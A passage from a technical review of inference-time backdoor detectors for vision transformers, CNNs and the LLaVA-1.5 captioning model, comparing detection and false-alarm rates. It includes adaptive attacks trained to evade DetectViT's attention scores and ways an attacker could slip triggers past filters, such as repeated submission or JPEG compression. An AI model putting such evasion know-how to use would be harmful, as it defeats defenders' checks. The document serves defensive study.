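| DRUPE, ResNet-34, traffic signs (GTSRB) | 74.7% | 25.1% | 83.1% → 14.9% | 75.0% → 40.3% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 63.1% | 31.8% | 99.6% → 38.2% | 57.5% → 39.0% |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 83.0% | 26.8% | 100.0% → 16.4% | 61.4% → 45.7% |

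The detection rate for DRUPE is lower partly because it counts backdoored images whose triggers failed. The trigger worked on 83.1% of the backdoored images before filtering, and 14.9% of all backdoored images got past the filter with a working trigger. The detector therefore stopped 82% of the working attacks, close to the 85% it stopped for BadEncoder.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. The filter flagged 25.1% of the clean traffic signs, so it could lower accuracy by at most 25.1 points, but the reported loss is 34.7 points. For BadCLIP on ResNet-50, the detector missed 36.9% of the backdoored images, yet the attack reportedly succeeded on 38.2%. Separate random runs might explain the second mismatch, but the first is too large for that.

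In their later paper, DetectViT, Huang and colleagues tested the detector on vision transformers:

- BadViT on DeiT-T, with photos of 101 kinds of object (Caltech-101): 90.61% detected, 18.42% false alarms
- TrojViT on DeiT-S, with TinyImageNet: 87.60% detected, 21.44% false alarms
- BadCLIP on ViT-B/32, with ImageNet: 86.97% detected, 26.78% false alarms

They also report the AUC, which is the chance that a random backdoored image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. It was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.82 for the three attacks, while guessing would give 0.5. These values suggest that better thresholds would not have helped much. For example, if some threshold had caught 85% of BadViT images with 5% false alarms, the AUC would probably have been about 0.92.

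The two papers are not independent evidence. The same six researchers wrote both, and the BadCLIP result on ViT-B/32 appears in each with an identical false-alarm rate of 26.78%. With 47,500 clean images and fresh random drops, a second run would be unlikely to match the first to two decimals. The detection rates differ in a single digit, 82.97% in one paper and 86.97% in the other. Huang and colleagues probably used the result of one run in both papers, and one of the two detection rates may be a typo.

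### Almost nothing caught in PASTA

*PASTA* (April 2026) tested the detector, under the name DBAVT, on a backdoored ViT-Base with six earlier attacks. Two of these, DBIA and BAVT, were not described earlier in this report. DBIA uses a square of 48 by 48 pixels, which covers nine of the network's patches. BAVT is by Subramanya and colleagues. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate. The paper labels the second figure "FNR" but defines it as the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

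| Attack | Ten ImageNet classes | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.6% / 9.6% | 0.0% / 9.4% | 3.4% / 10.4% | 0.1% / 9.2% |
| TrojViT | 0.2% / 11.2% | 3.8% / 9.8% | 0.0% / 8.0% | 49.4% / 16.2% |
| BadViT | 35.4% / 11.0% | 0.0% / 9.8% | 0.5% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 10.0% |
| DBIA | 0.0% / 10.6% | 0.0% / 9.0% | 0.0% / 8.6% | 0.0% / 10.0% |
| BAVT | 29.0% / 9.6% | 15.3% / 9.4% | 22.8% / 8.6% | 7.2% / 11.2% |
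| WaNet | 4.4% / 9.6% | 0.6% / 10.6% | 0.2% / 7.4% | 0.2% / 10.8% |

The paper reports average rates of 10.34% for detection and 9.79% for false alarms. These averages include four variants of the PASTA attack and differ slightly from the averages of the published table cells, which are 9.65% and 9.87%. For the six earlier attacks alone, the detector caught 7.2% of backdoored images and flagged 10.0% of clean ones. Flagging a tenth of all images at random would have caught more backdoored images. In 19 of the 24 cases, the detector flagged backdoored images less often than clean ones.

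A detector with no useful signal would flag both groups equally often. Here the triggers made images less likely than average to be flagged, as would happen if the detector flagged only images with unstable labels and most triggers kept the label stable.

### One working test or two

The research groups' false-alarm rates differ by about as much as one test adds. DetectViT's rates of 18.4% and 21.4% are close to the 20% ceiling for two working tests, while *PASTA*'s average of 10% is consistent with one. The higher rates, up to 31.8%, would also require mismatched calibration images or different thresholds.

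The accuracy figures in *BackdoorIDS* also suggest that both tests flagged clean images there. Filtering flagged 22.7% of clean images for BadEncoder and lowered clean accuracy by 19.9 points, so the network had classified about 87% of the flagged images correctly. For BadCLIP, that share was 58% on ResNet-50 and 59% on ViT-B/32. All three shares are close to or above the network's overall accuracy. Dropping alone should produce a much lower share, such as the roughly 31% in *DF-LoGiT*, and alarms from shuffling would raise it.

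In *PASTA*, the silent test was probably shuffling. The paper measured how each attack coped with the two operations on the ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Attack | Attack success before | After dropping | After shuffling | Clean accuracy before | After dropping | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 58.2% | 55.8% | 89.0% | 71.4% | 66.6% |
| TrojViT | 99.6% | 74.0% | 93.2% | 96.4% | 72.6% | 61.0% |
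| BadViT | 100.0% | 54.2% | 66.0% | 96.0% | 78.4% | 66.0% |
| DBIA | 100.0% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| BAVT | 77.4% | 29.0% | 35.5% | 86.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| WaNet | 92.4% | 92.2% | 83.2% | 92.8% | 71.0% | 61.2% |

DBIA is the clearest case. Its trigger still worked after shuffling on 99.6% of images, so a shuffle changed the label only 0.4% of the time. At that rate, at least 92% of the DBIA images would keep their label through all twenty shuffles. Any shuffle threshold $k_s$ of 1 or more would flag all of these images, but the detector flagged none. If it used the same kind of shuffle, either $k_s$ was 0 or the shuffling test didn't run.

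A threshold of 0 is quite likely here, though *PASTA* does not report its thresholds. Under the strict rule of Doan and colleagues, the threshold is 0 if as few as a tenth of the clean images keep their label through every shuffle. After one shuffle, the networks still classified 61% to 69% of the clean images in the ten-class subset correctly. A tenth of the images could easily have texture or colour distinctive enough to keep their label every time.

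The detection rates on the same subset also look like those of a dropping test. The detector caught 29.0% of BAVT images and 35.4% of BadViT images, the two attacks that dropping weakened most. It caught fewer than 5% of the images from each of the other four attacks. A single-patch version of the PASTA attack also fits, since dropping cut its success rate to 38.2% and the detector caught 31.4% of its images. The BAVT figures are rough, however, because they are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests a test on only 31 backdoored images.

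### Why a broken trigger can still escape

Patch dropping made the BadNets attack fail on about 42% of the ten-class images, but the detector caught only 0.6% of them. The classifier's labels for clean images changed less often on average, since clean accuracy fell by only 18 percentage points.

As in *DF-LoGiT*, the likely reason is that the least stable tenth of the clean images sets the threshold. If the labels of those images change in more than 60% of drops, the threshold $k_d$ is 12 for twenty trials. A BadNets image whose label changes in 42% of drops would average 8.4 changes and exceed 12 only about 3% of the time.

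How much of each image *PASTA* dropped therefore matters. *PASTA* reports repeating each operation 100 times on randomly selected patches or pairs of patches, which could mean 100 separate trials, or 100 drops or swaps on the same image before classifying it. The second reading is more likely because every rate after dropping or shuffling, except BAVT's, is a multiple of 0.2%, as expected if the network classified each of 500 images once. Averaging over 100 separate trials would usually produce finer fractions.

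If the operations used the network's own 14 × 14 grid, dropping 100 different patches would remove 51% of the image, and a one-patch trigger would survive 49% of the time. If the same patch could be picked more than once, about 40% of the image would be removed, and the trigger would survive 60% of the time. The measured success rates after dropping, 58.2% for BadNets and 54.2% for BadViT, fall between these two survival rates. With the roughly 10% dropping that Doan and colleagues recommend, a one-patch trigger should survive about 90% of the time.

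Under the same reading, the shuffle is also milder than theirs. After 100 random swaps on a 14 × 14 grid, about 36% of the patches would still be in their original places, compared with 0.5% after a full shuffle. The BadNets results offer a way to check this. When *PASTA* moved the BadNets trigger around otherwise intact images, the trigger worked at only 14.3% of positions on average. If scrambling the rest of the image had no effect, the trigger would therefore succeed about 45% of the time after 100 swaps and about 15% after a full shuffle. The measured rate was 55.8%, which is closer to the rate expected after 100 swaps.

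BadViT doesn't fit this calculation. Its trigger worked at every position in an intact image, so moving it should not have lowered its success rate, but shuffling cut the rate to 66.0%. Either the scrambled surroundings weakened the trigger, or the shuffled pieces did not line up with the network's patches. The detection experiment may also have used different settings from these measurements. The published numbers support the conclusion that *PASTA*'s operations differed from the recommended ones, with heavier dropping and perhaps milder shuffling.

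### Differences between the attacks

Attacks with the same name also differed between experiments. *PASTA* measured each trigger's pixel change as the Euclidean distance between the clean and the backdoored image. The BadViT trigger had a distance of 42 on the ten-class subset, where the detector caught 35.4% of the backdoored images. On the other three datasets, the distance was between 69 and 209, and the detector caught at most 0.5%. TrojViT also had its smallest distance on CIFAR-100, the only dataset where the detector caught a substantial share of its images.

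The dropping threshold for TrojViT on CIFAR-100 was probably too low for the test images, which would have raised both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Its false-alarm rate was 16.2%, the highest of the 24 cases. A stronger trigger would also explain the misses, since it could plausibly keep working when many nearby patches are black, but BadNets shows no such pattern.

Yuan and colleagues' own test of BadViT helps to decide between the explanations. Their dropping test could not tell backdoored images from clean ones even at close to the recommended drop rate, so milder dropping would probably not have made the detector work in *PASTA*. DetectViT's 90.61% must have come from something other than dropping, most likely shuffling, because BadViT's trigger works almost anywhere in the image. With whole pieces and a threshold above 0, shuffling could catch most of these images even if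 dropping caught none.

This account reconciles all three results for BadViT, but it needs confirmation. DetectViT used a smaller network, DeiT-T, and a different dataset, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many images each test flagged. Publishing each image's $F_d$ and $F_s$, along with both thresholds, would show whether the account is correct. A defender can more simply check whether $k_s$ is 0 after calibration.

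### Vision transformers compared with ResNets

Doan and colleagues concluded that patch processing affects backdoors in a way unique to vision transformers, and Huang and colleagues likewise describe the detector as weak on CNNs. The results of Huang and colleagues support this for only one of three attacks:

| Attack | ResNet: detected / false alarms | ViT: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
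| BadEncoder | 84.3% / 22.7% (ResNet-18) | 85.4% / 21.6% (ViT-T) |
| DRUPE | 74.7% / 25.1% (ResNet-34) | 75.9% / 23.7% (ViT-T) |
| BadCLIP | 63.1% / 31.8% (ResNet-50) | 83.0% / 26.8% (ViT-B/32) |

For BadEncoder and DRUPE, the detector did only slightly better on the vision transformer (ViT) than on the ResNets. These comparisons aren't exact, because Huang and colleagues pre-trained the ResNets with SimCLR and the ViT with Mugs, two different methods of learning from unlabelled images. They also tested BadEncoder on house numbers with the ResNet and on traffic signs with the ViT. The results could be close only because these differences happen to cancel out, but they aren't evidence of a general weakness on CNNs. In the same paper, the detector caught a slightly larger share of BadEncoder images on ResNet-18 than of BadCLIP images on ViT-B/32.

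The BadCLIP comparison is better controlled because it used the same attack and test images for both networks. The ViT's detection rate was 20 points higher and its false-alarm rate was 5 points lower. A different threshold alone could not explain this, because a looser threshold raises both rates. A difference in how well the networks worked could not explain it either, because the attack succeeded on almost every image in both cases and clean accuracy differed by only 4 points.

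The trigger's position may be one reason. ViT-B/32 cuts the image into a 7 × 7 grid of 32-pixel patches, so a centred 32-pixel square fills exactly one patch. The ViT receives the whole trigger as a single vector, while ResNet-50's filters combine the square with its surroundings. This might help the trigger survive shuffling on the ViT. But using a vision transformer doesn't guarantee that the detector will work, since every network in *PASTA*'s detection experiment was one.

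### Running time

The patch-processing detector is slow whether or not it detects a backdoored image. Huang and colleagues measured 0.83 seconds per image on ViT-B/32, so screening ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 11.5 hours. DetectViT would take less than 15 minutes.

The running time depends heavily on the network and image size. In *BackdoorIDS*, the detector took 0.08 seconds per image on the small ResNets with 32-pixel images, but 0.93 seconds on CLIP's ResNet-50.

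## Triggers, tasks and images outside the tests' assumptions

The patch-processing detector treats an image as clean if its predicted label changes at most $k_d$ times under dropping and at least $k_s$ times under shuffling. Most clean images meet both conditions, but a backdoored image also meets them if its trigger still works when a few patches are dropped and stops working when the patches are shuffled. The detector also needs a network that returns one label from a fixed list. Its published tests used triggers that an attacker added to the image without trying to evade the detector.

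### A trigger that neither test catches

In an appendix to DetectViT, Huang and colleagues tested the detector on vision transformers with five more attacks. BadEncoder and DRUPE use the white corner square. Low-Frequency uses a pattern of low spatial frequencies, so its brightness changes gradually across the image. Blended-Optimized lays a tuned pattern over the whole image. Label-Consistent differs mainly in how it poisons the training data.

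| Attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 85.44% | 21.58% | 0.83 |
| DRUPE | 75.95% | 23.68% | 0.78 |
| Low-Frequency | 100.00% | 17.05% | 0.87 |
| Blended-Optimized | 88.20% | 20.86% | 0.85 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.00% | 20.21% | 0.47 |

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) introduced an attack that poisons only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, as the original ReFool attack does. The network can learn to recognise such images in the normal way and ignore the trigger. The attack therefore alters each image slightly before adding the trigger, making the object harder for a network to recognise but not for a person, so that the trigger becomes the more useful cue. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also used a version without this alteration, but had to poison more images to make it work.

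At inference, the attacker only has to put the trigger on an image, as with BadNets. The detector never receives the altered training images, so the unusual poisoning does not by itself explain the detector's failure.

The detector flagged about 20% of the clean images but none of the backdoored ones. Its AUC of 0.47 is close to chance, but a detector that guessed would have flagged both groups at about the same rate. The backdoored images must therefore have had counts in the middle of the range, like those of an average clean image. A failed trigger would not explain the result either, because the images would then have behaved like clean ones and the detector would have flagged about a fifth of them.

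The likely explanation is that the trigger still works after patches are dropped but not after they are shuffled, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. The trigger in the 2019 paper is a black-and-white pattern in the corner. If it still works with a few patches missing, the label rarely changes and $F_d$ stays at or below $k_d$. If it works only in its original place, shuffling disables it and the network classifies a scrambled photo, so the label changes about as often as it would for a clean image and $F_s$ stays at or above $k_s$. Many triggers depend on position, as *PASTA* found for BadNets. Measuring the attack success rate after dropping and after shuffling would test this explanation.

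The Low-Frequency result fits the reasoning behind shuffling. A gradual change in brightness looks almost uniform within one patch, so moving the patches preserves much of it. But the 100% detection rate depends on a threshold that also flags 17% of clean images. An AUC of 0.87 means that about 13% of clean images look more suspicious than a typical backdoored one. If the score behind the AUC ranks images in the same order as the two thresholds do, cutting false alarms to 5% would bring the detection rate below 40%.

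### Redundant triggers and an early test of BadViT

Redundant triggers keep working when patch dropping removes part of them. In *PASTA*, the detector caught at most 4% of the images that carried such triggers. Redundancy alone cannot explain such low rates, since the detector caught at most 3.4% of images with the ordinary BadNets trigger in the same experiment.

The detector also performed badly in the dropping test that Yuan and colleagues ran against BadViT, published at CVPR 2023. The test covered four drop rates and three trial counts, without shuffling. Each cell gives the share of backdoored images flagged, then the share of clean images flagged, as they read the results.

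| Patches dropped | 10 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.9% / 70.7% | 98.4% / 98.0% | 99.6% / 99.6% |
| 2% | 49.1% / 47.9% | 85.2% / 86.2% | 89.6% / 88.6% |
| 5% | 23.0% / 25.9% | 37.5% / 40.3% | 35.9% / 38.1% |
| 10% | 12.8% / 15.0% | 12.4% / 17.2% | 15.0% / 17.4% |

The two shares never differ by more than five percentage points, so Yuan and colleagues conclude that dropping cannot detect BadViT. Their conclusion depends on reading the "TNR" column as the false-alarm rate. If the label had its usual meaning, true negative rate, the detector would be almost perfect at a 1% drop rate and 100 trials, wrongly flagging only 0.4% of clean images. The confusion may come from the mistaken plot caption in Doan and colleagues' paper.

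The usual meaning makes other results in the table implausible. With 10% of patches dropped and ten trials, the detector would flag 85% of clean images but only 13% of backdoored ones. The near-perfect result would also be hard to explain, because 100 trials at a 1% drop rate would never drop a one-patch trigger on more than a third of images. Yuan and colleagues' reading is therefore more likely.

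Even so, the experiment doesn't seem to follow the detector's published rule. A threshold at the 90th percentile should keep false alarms at about 10% or less for every drop rate. Removing fewer patches should also change fewer labels, yet the detector flagged far more images at the lowest drop rates. Yuan and colleagues don't report the threshold or percentile they used. The bottom row is the most informative because it uses the drop rate Doan and colleagues recommend and its false-alarm rates are closest to 10%. In that row, the detector flagged backdoored images slightly less often than clean ones.

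### Models that write captions

Both label-change counts rely on comparing labels. A captioning model outputs a sentence instead of a label, and two different sentences can describe the same picture equally well.

BadVision attacks LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. Its vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a language model writes text from them. The attack plants a backdoor in the encoder and activates it with a tuned trigger that covers the whole image. Huang and colleagues chose "plane" as the target and counted an attack as successful if the caption mentioned a plane.

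Two papers by Huang and colleagues differ on whether the patch-processing detector can handle this task. DetectViT describes it as entirely inapplicable because LLaVA produces free text. BackdoorIDS reports a test on 100 backdoored BadVision images and 1,900 clean images, in which the detector caught 41% of the backdoored images and wrongly flagged 27.54% of the clean ones. Filtering cut the attack success rate from 99% to 58%. It also lowered the captions' CIDEr score, which measures how closely they match captions written by people, from 85.30 to 62.11. One would expect this 27% fall if every rejected clean image received a score of zero.

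BackdoorIDS doesn't explain how the detector obtained labels. Comparing the captions word for word would work poorly, since small differences in wording would count as label changes and push both counts towards $T$ for clean and backdoored images alike. Checking each caption for the word "plane" would avoid this, but a defender doesn't know the target.

The running times suggest that the patch-processing detector used only LLaVA's vision encoder. LLaVA took 9.88 seconds to process one image, and the detector took 15.1 seconds. With ten drops and ten shuffles, the detector would need 21 captions, which would take about three and a half minutes if the model wrote them one after another. The detector took 17 times as long per image on LLaVA as on the vision transformer with the BadCLIP backdoor, close to the 16 times for BackdoorIDS, which uses only the vision encoder. However, generating captions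 in parallel could also have saved time.

If so, Huang and colleagues must have derived labels from the encoder's vectors, perhaps by matching each picture to the nearest name on a list of classes, as CLIP does. This would reconcile the two papers, because the published detector cannot judge captions but could run with an added labelling step. The result would then depend on the list as well as the detector. A trigger that changes the caption without moving the picture to another class on the list would not change the label.

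### Triggers that occur naturally

An attacker can use a trigger that is foreign to the scene, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, or an ordinary feature, such as snow. If a network learns to label any sign with snow on it "speed limit", an unaltered photo of a snowy stop sign activates the backdoor.

Huang and colleagues say that DetectViT is limited against attacks that use natural features from outside the network's usual range of images. They argue that other detectors working at inference have the same problem because nothing distinguishes the poisoned images from clean ones. They report no experiment on such attacks.

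The dropping test would probably miss the snow, as it misses a reflection, because there is no small foreign object to remove. Shuffling might sometimes detect it, because snow's texture survives in small pieces. The label could then stay "speed limit" through most shuffles and produce a low $F_s$. That would make the snowy stop sign look suspicious, but the test could not distinguish it from a clean image whose texture keeps its label stable. A natural trigger with a definite shape, such as a bicycle, would be harder to detect by shuffling, which would break it up along with the rest of the picture.

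Natural triggers also make the calibration set harder to keep clean. A defender can exclude altered images by taking the photos personally, but some of those photos may still show snowy signs, since the defender doesn't know which natural feature to leave out. If the network keeps the target label for these photos through every shuffle, they lower $k_s$ just as deliberately poisoned images would.

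### Attackers who know about the detector

Doan and colleagues did not include an adaptive evaluation, which tests a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and designs the attack to evade it. Yuan and colleagues trained BadViT to draw attention to its trigger, and *PASTA* trained its attack to leave both the picture and the attention map nearly unchanged, but neither trained a backdoor directly against $F_d$ and $F_s$. Their results show how well the detector handles some difficult triggers, but not how well it would do against an attacker who optimised for both counts.

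Huang and colleagues tested their own detector, DetectViT, against adaptive attacks, but did not test the patch-processing detector this way. One of DetectViT's two attention scores is high when the heads focus on the same patches, and the other is high when some heads focus much more narrowly than others. During backdoor training, they penalised one or both scores to make the backdoored images' scores look normal. The attack success rates in the table were measured before filtering, and the last column gives clean accuracy or, for BadVision, the CIDEr score.

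| Attack | Scores penalised | Detection rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy or CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | none | 100% | 100% | 83.04 |
| BadViT | both | 100% | 100% | 40.66 |
| BadCLIP | none | 100% | 99.99% | 61.39 |
| BadCLIP | both | 0.32% | 14.93% | 61.42 |
| BadVision | none | 96% | 99% | 85.40 |
| BadVision | uneven focus only | 0% | 35% | 85.20 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide from DetectViT without destroying the attack. This holds for BadViT, which lost half of its clean accuracy and was still detected. The conclusion is less convincing for BadVision. Before the penalty, DetectViT caught 96% of backdoored images, so at most 4% could both pass and produce the target caption. Afterwards 35% did, with almost no loss of caption quality, although fewer backdoored images produced the target caption overall.

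An adaptive evaluation of the patch-processing detector needs to measure the share of backdoored images that pass both tests and still receive the target label. The detection rate alone would count images that pass but don't receive the target label as successes for the attacker, and the attack success rate alone would include images that the detector stops. The evaluation should also measure clean accuracy, since users may reject a network that performs poorly on ordinary images.

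The evaluation would need to recompute $k_d$ and $k_s$ for every attacked network. Both thresholds depend on how the network labels clean images, and an attacker who trains the network can influence those labels as well as the response to the trigger. Reporting the two tests separately would show whether evading one makes the other more likely to flag the image. For example, a trigger spread out to survive dropping may also survive shuffling and produce a suspiciously low $F_s$.

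The same image can fail one check and pass the next because each check draws new random patches and patch orders. If the detector flags an image 90% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. The detection rate for a single check therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who can keep trying, unless the defender reuses the same random choices for repeated images or blocks the sender after an alarm.

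## Other tests that perturb the input, and how they differ

Other tests for single images alter the image in ways other than dropping or shuffling patches, or use the network's probabilities or internal vectors instead of its labels. Some flag an image when the network's response changes too little, as shuffling does, and others when it changes too much, as dropping does. A few methods try to remove the trigger instead of rejecting the image.

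### Overlaying other pictures

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with random pictures from a small held-out set and classifies each mixture. The label of a clean stop sign should vary with the picture laid over it. If the sign carries the yellow square, the classifier should still label most of the mixtures "speed limit".

STRIP measures this variation by entropy. For a list of label probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$, entropy is

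$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. STRIP flags an image if the entropy of the predictions for its mixtures is at or below a boundary. Low variation is therefore suspicious, as under shuffling. Entropy can also rank two images that both keep their label in every trial, so it avoids the ties that can disable the shuffling test. In return, the defender needs the network's probabilities as well as its labels.

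In one example, Gao and colleagues stamped a corner square on 600 of 50,000 handwritten digits and relabelled them as 7. They then blended 1,000 random digits into each of several test digits. The network always classified the blends as 7 when the test digit had the square, but its predictions varied when the square was absent. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of backdoored images overall on handwritten digits, CIFAR10 and GTSRB.

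STRIP's blending fades the trigger along with the photo, so the test needs a trigger that still works when weakened. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUC of 0.989 for BadNets but only 0.475 for WaNet. WaNet warps the image instead of adding a pattern, and overlaying an unwarped picture probably hides the warp. STRIP's AUC was similarly low, at 0.498, for an attack that gives every image a different trigger.

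Subramanya and colleagues tried STRIP on ImageNet with 100 overlays per image. Clean and backdoored images had similar entropies on both ResNet and ResMLP, a network without attention. They conclude that entropy works poorly on large, varied datasets. But their local triggers worked on only 23% to 27% of images with ResMLP, and they appear to have averaged over all the stamped images. If so, most of the images in that average would have behaved like clean ones because the attack had failed on them.

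### Brightening and damaging the image

SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel value by a constant and caps the results at the maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying by 5 turns 0.1 into 0.5 and everything from 0.2 upwards into 1, so most photos wash out. A pure yellow square doesn't change, because its red and green values are already 1 and its blue value is 0.

For a set $S$ of multipliers, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, the score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

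$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in S : C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\,\}\right|}{|S|}.$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, and SCALE-UP flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold $T$. With five multipliers, the score can take only six values, so ties are common.

Guo and colleagues first observed the effect on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. As the multiplier grew, the backdoored network's confidence in its original prediction fell for clean images but stayed fairly steady for backdoored ones. They also offer a proof, but it uses kernel regression, a simpler model, in place of the network and covers the limit in which poisoned training images become as numerous as clean ones. An attacker who poisons less than 10% of the data is far from that limit, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

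Clean images of some classes keep their label under brightening more often than those of other classes. A second version of SCALE-UP therefore uses a few clean images per class to adjust each score for what is typical of the predicted class. The shuffling test could use the same correction, since its false alarms are also concentrated in certain classes, such as priority-road signs.

TeCo, by Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues (2023), damages the image in several ways, such as blurring. An image is suspicious if its predicted label withstands some kinds of damage much better than others. For example, a trigger might still work after a change in brightness but fail under slight blur.

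### Masking until the trigger fails

BackdoorIDS, by Huang and colleagues, blacks out more and more of the image and looks for a sudden jump in its embedding. It relies on the early stability of backdoored images that Doan and colleagues' results seem to contradict. The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut the image into a 16 × 16 grid and black out the patches one after another, in random order, until three quarters are gone. This gives a series of about 190 images.
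2. Compute the embedding of each image in the series.
3. Take the first five embeddings and find the average distance between them, $\tilde P$. The distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Multiply by a scaling factor to get a radius, $r = s\tilde P$.
5. Group all the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points with enough neighbours within the radius. Flag the image if the result has more than one cluster.

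This example uses invented numbers, with $s = 50$. If the first five embeddings of a backdoored image are 0.0002 apart on average, the radius is $50 \times 0.0002 = 0.01$. When the masking breaks the trigger, the embedding moves by 0.3 and starts a second cluster. A clean image might begin with an average distance of 0.004, which gives a radius of 0.2, and then drift in steps small enough to stay in one cluster.

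The standard for each image thus comes from that image, so the method needs no calibration images, but someone still has to choose $s$. Huang and colleagues used 5 for ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. A lower value catches more backdoored images but also raises more false alarms, which a defender cannot count without clean images.

| Attack and network | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
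| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.78% | 17.38% |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.08% | 28.38% |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.84% | 25.76% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00% | 23.78% |

BackdoorIDS's false-alarm rates are only somewhat lower than those of the patch-processing detector in the same experiments. One possible cause is that BackdoorIDS counts clusters by counting distinct labels. DBSCAN leaves isolated points outside every cluster, but standard software gives them a label of their own, so a single stray embedding could be enough to flag a clean image.

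A coarser grid, with 8 × 8 patches, cut the false-alarm rate for BadCLIP on ViT-B/32 from 25.76% to 6.67%, but also lowered the detection rate by about nine points. If 5% of images are backdoored, as in these tests, the share of flagged images that carry a trigger rises from 16% to 41%. The coarser grid also needs a quarter as many passes.

Huang and colleagues checked the 109 backdoored images from the DRUPE attack that BackdoorIDS missed and found that the trigger worked on only 49% of them, so the misses are less harmful than the detection rate suggests. The same breakdown implies that about 64% of clean images passed the filter and were classified correctly, but the paper reports a clean accuracy of 55.95% after filtering and doesn't explain the difference.

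The method failed to detect backdoored images on BadCLIP with ViT-B/32 when they were compressed at a JPEG quality setting below 40. An attacker could exploit this by compressing the image first, provided the trigger survives compression.

### Comparing attention heads

DetectViT, the later method by Huang and colleagues, measures the class token's attention to each patch, separately for every head, without altering the image. On a clean image, the heads attend to different parts of the picture, and their attention is about equally concentrated. A strong local trigger can make all the heads attend to the same spot, while a faint whole-image trigger may affect some heads much more than others.

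Let $a^{\ell,h}$ be the attention of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, scaled to add up to one over the patches. The two scores are

$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_\ell \, \underset{h<h'}{\text{mean}} \, \cos\!\left(a^{\ell,h}, a^{\ell,h'}\right), \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \max_\ell \, \underset{h}{\text{Var}} \, H\!\left(a^{\ell,h}\right).$$

The first measures agreement between heads and the second the spread of their entropies; either can raise the alarm.

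On BadCLIP, DetectViT detected every backdoored image, with 0.17% false alarms. All of these detections came from the agreement score. On BadVision, whose trigger covers the whole image, the agreement score caught nothing, while the entropy score caught 96% with 3% false alarms. The shape of a trigger doesn't always determine which score rises. DRUPE uses a local white square, yet DetectViT caught it almost entirely through the entropy score.

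The defender must be able to read the attention weights, so the method can't be used with a service that returns only labels. Huang and colleagues list natural triggers as a limit and add that the method may not work on networks without a class token. A trigger that controls the label without attracting attention, such as Yuan and colleagues' white square across patch borders, would also be hard to detect, but the DetectViT experiments don't test such triggers separately.

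### Four tests on the same attacks

Huang and colleagues ran four of these tests on vision transformers with the same backdoors. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate, in percent.

| Attack | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BackdoorIDS | DetectViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 88.7 / 30.7 | 78.0 / 61.9 | 80.8 / 9.7 | 100 / 1.6 |
| TrojViT | 85.0 / 42.0 | 55.0 / 51.8 | 5.0 / 10.8 | 90.8 / 5.9 |
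| BadCLIP | 91.8 / 65.0 | 99.2 / 39.5 | 93.2 / 16.9 | 100 / 0.2 |
| BadEncoder | 63.3 / 10.3 | 54.9 / 62.3 | 96.0 / 17.1 | 99.4 / 5.3 |
| DRUPE | 47.2 / 6.9 | 48.1 / 65.8 | 95.1 / 22.1 | 95.6 / 4.4 |
| Low-Frequency | 100 / 11.3 | 99.6 / 62.4 | 0 / 26.0 | 93.4 / 7.1 |
| Label-Consistent | 84.0 / 13.1 | 66.8 / 57.0 | 14.6 / 25.5 | 94.0 / 6.5 |
| Blended-Optimized | 95.2 / 17.4 | 12.1 / 29.7 | 45.0 / 12.8 | 99.1 / 0.6 |

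DetectViT has the best overall results, but its designers also chose the settings for the methods it was compared with. Those settings clearly matter, since BackdoorIDS has a false alarm rate of 16.9% on BadCLIP in this comparison and 25.8% in its own paper, with the same attack and encoder.

SCALE-UP caught 84% of the Label-Consistent images, while the patch-processing detector caught none. SCALE-UP brightens the image, which leaves the trigger intact and in place, and a black-and-white pattern doesn't change colour. The white square used by BadEncoder and DRUPE also stays white, but much of the photo around it turns white too, which may hide the square's edges. On BadCLIP, the false-alarm rate was 65%, which suggests that CLIP recognises many clean photos even after strong brightening.

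TeCo flagged more than half of the clean images in six of the eight cases. Its AUC was between 0.35 and 0.42 for BadEncoder, DRUPE and Blended-Optimized, so it tended to score clean images as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

BackdoorIDS fails on TrojViT because that backdoor sits in the part of the network that turns the embedding into a label, so the embedding has no jump to detect. On Low-Frequency, the trigger may have survived the masking all the way through, so the embedding never jumped. This is more likely than Huang and colleagues' explanation that such triggers leave embeddings looking much like clean ones. If that were the reason, BackdoorIDS should have flagged about a quarter of the backdoored images, as it did the clean ones, but it flagged none.

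### Covering the trigger and classifying again

Attention can also help locate a trigger. Subramanya and colleagues black out the 30 × 30 pixel square with the highest values in an image's interpretation map, then classify the image again. They do this to every image without first deciding whether it is suspicious.

The method was tested on an attack whose trigger is absent from the training images and appears only at inference. Each cell gives the rate before and after blocking.

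| Network | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
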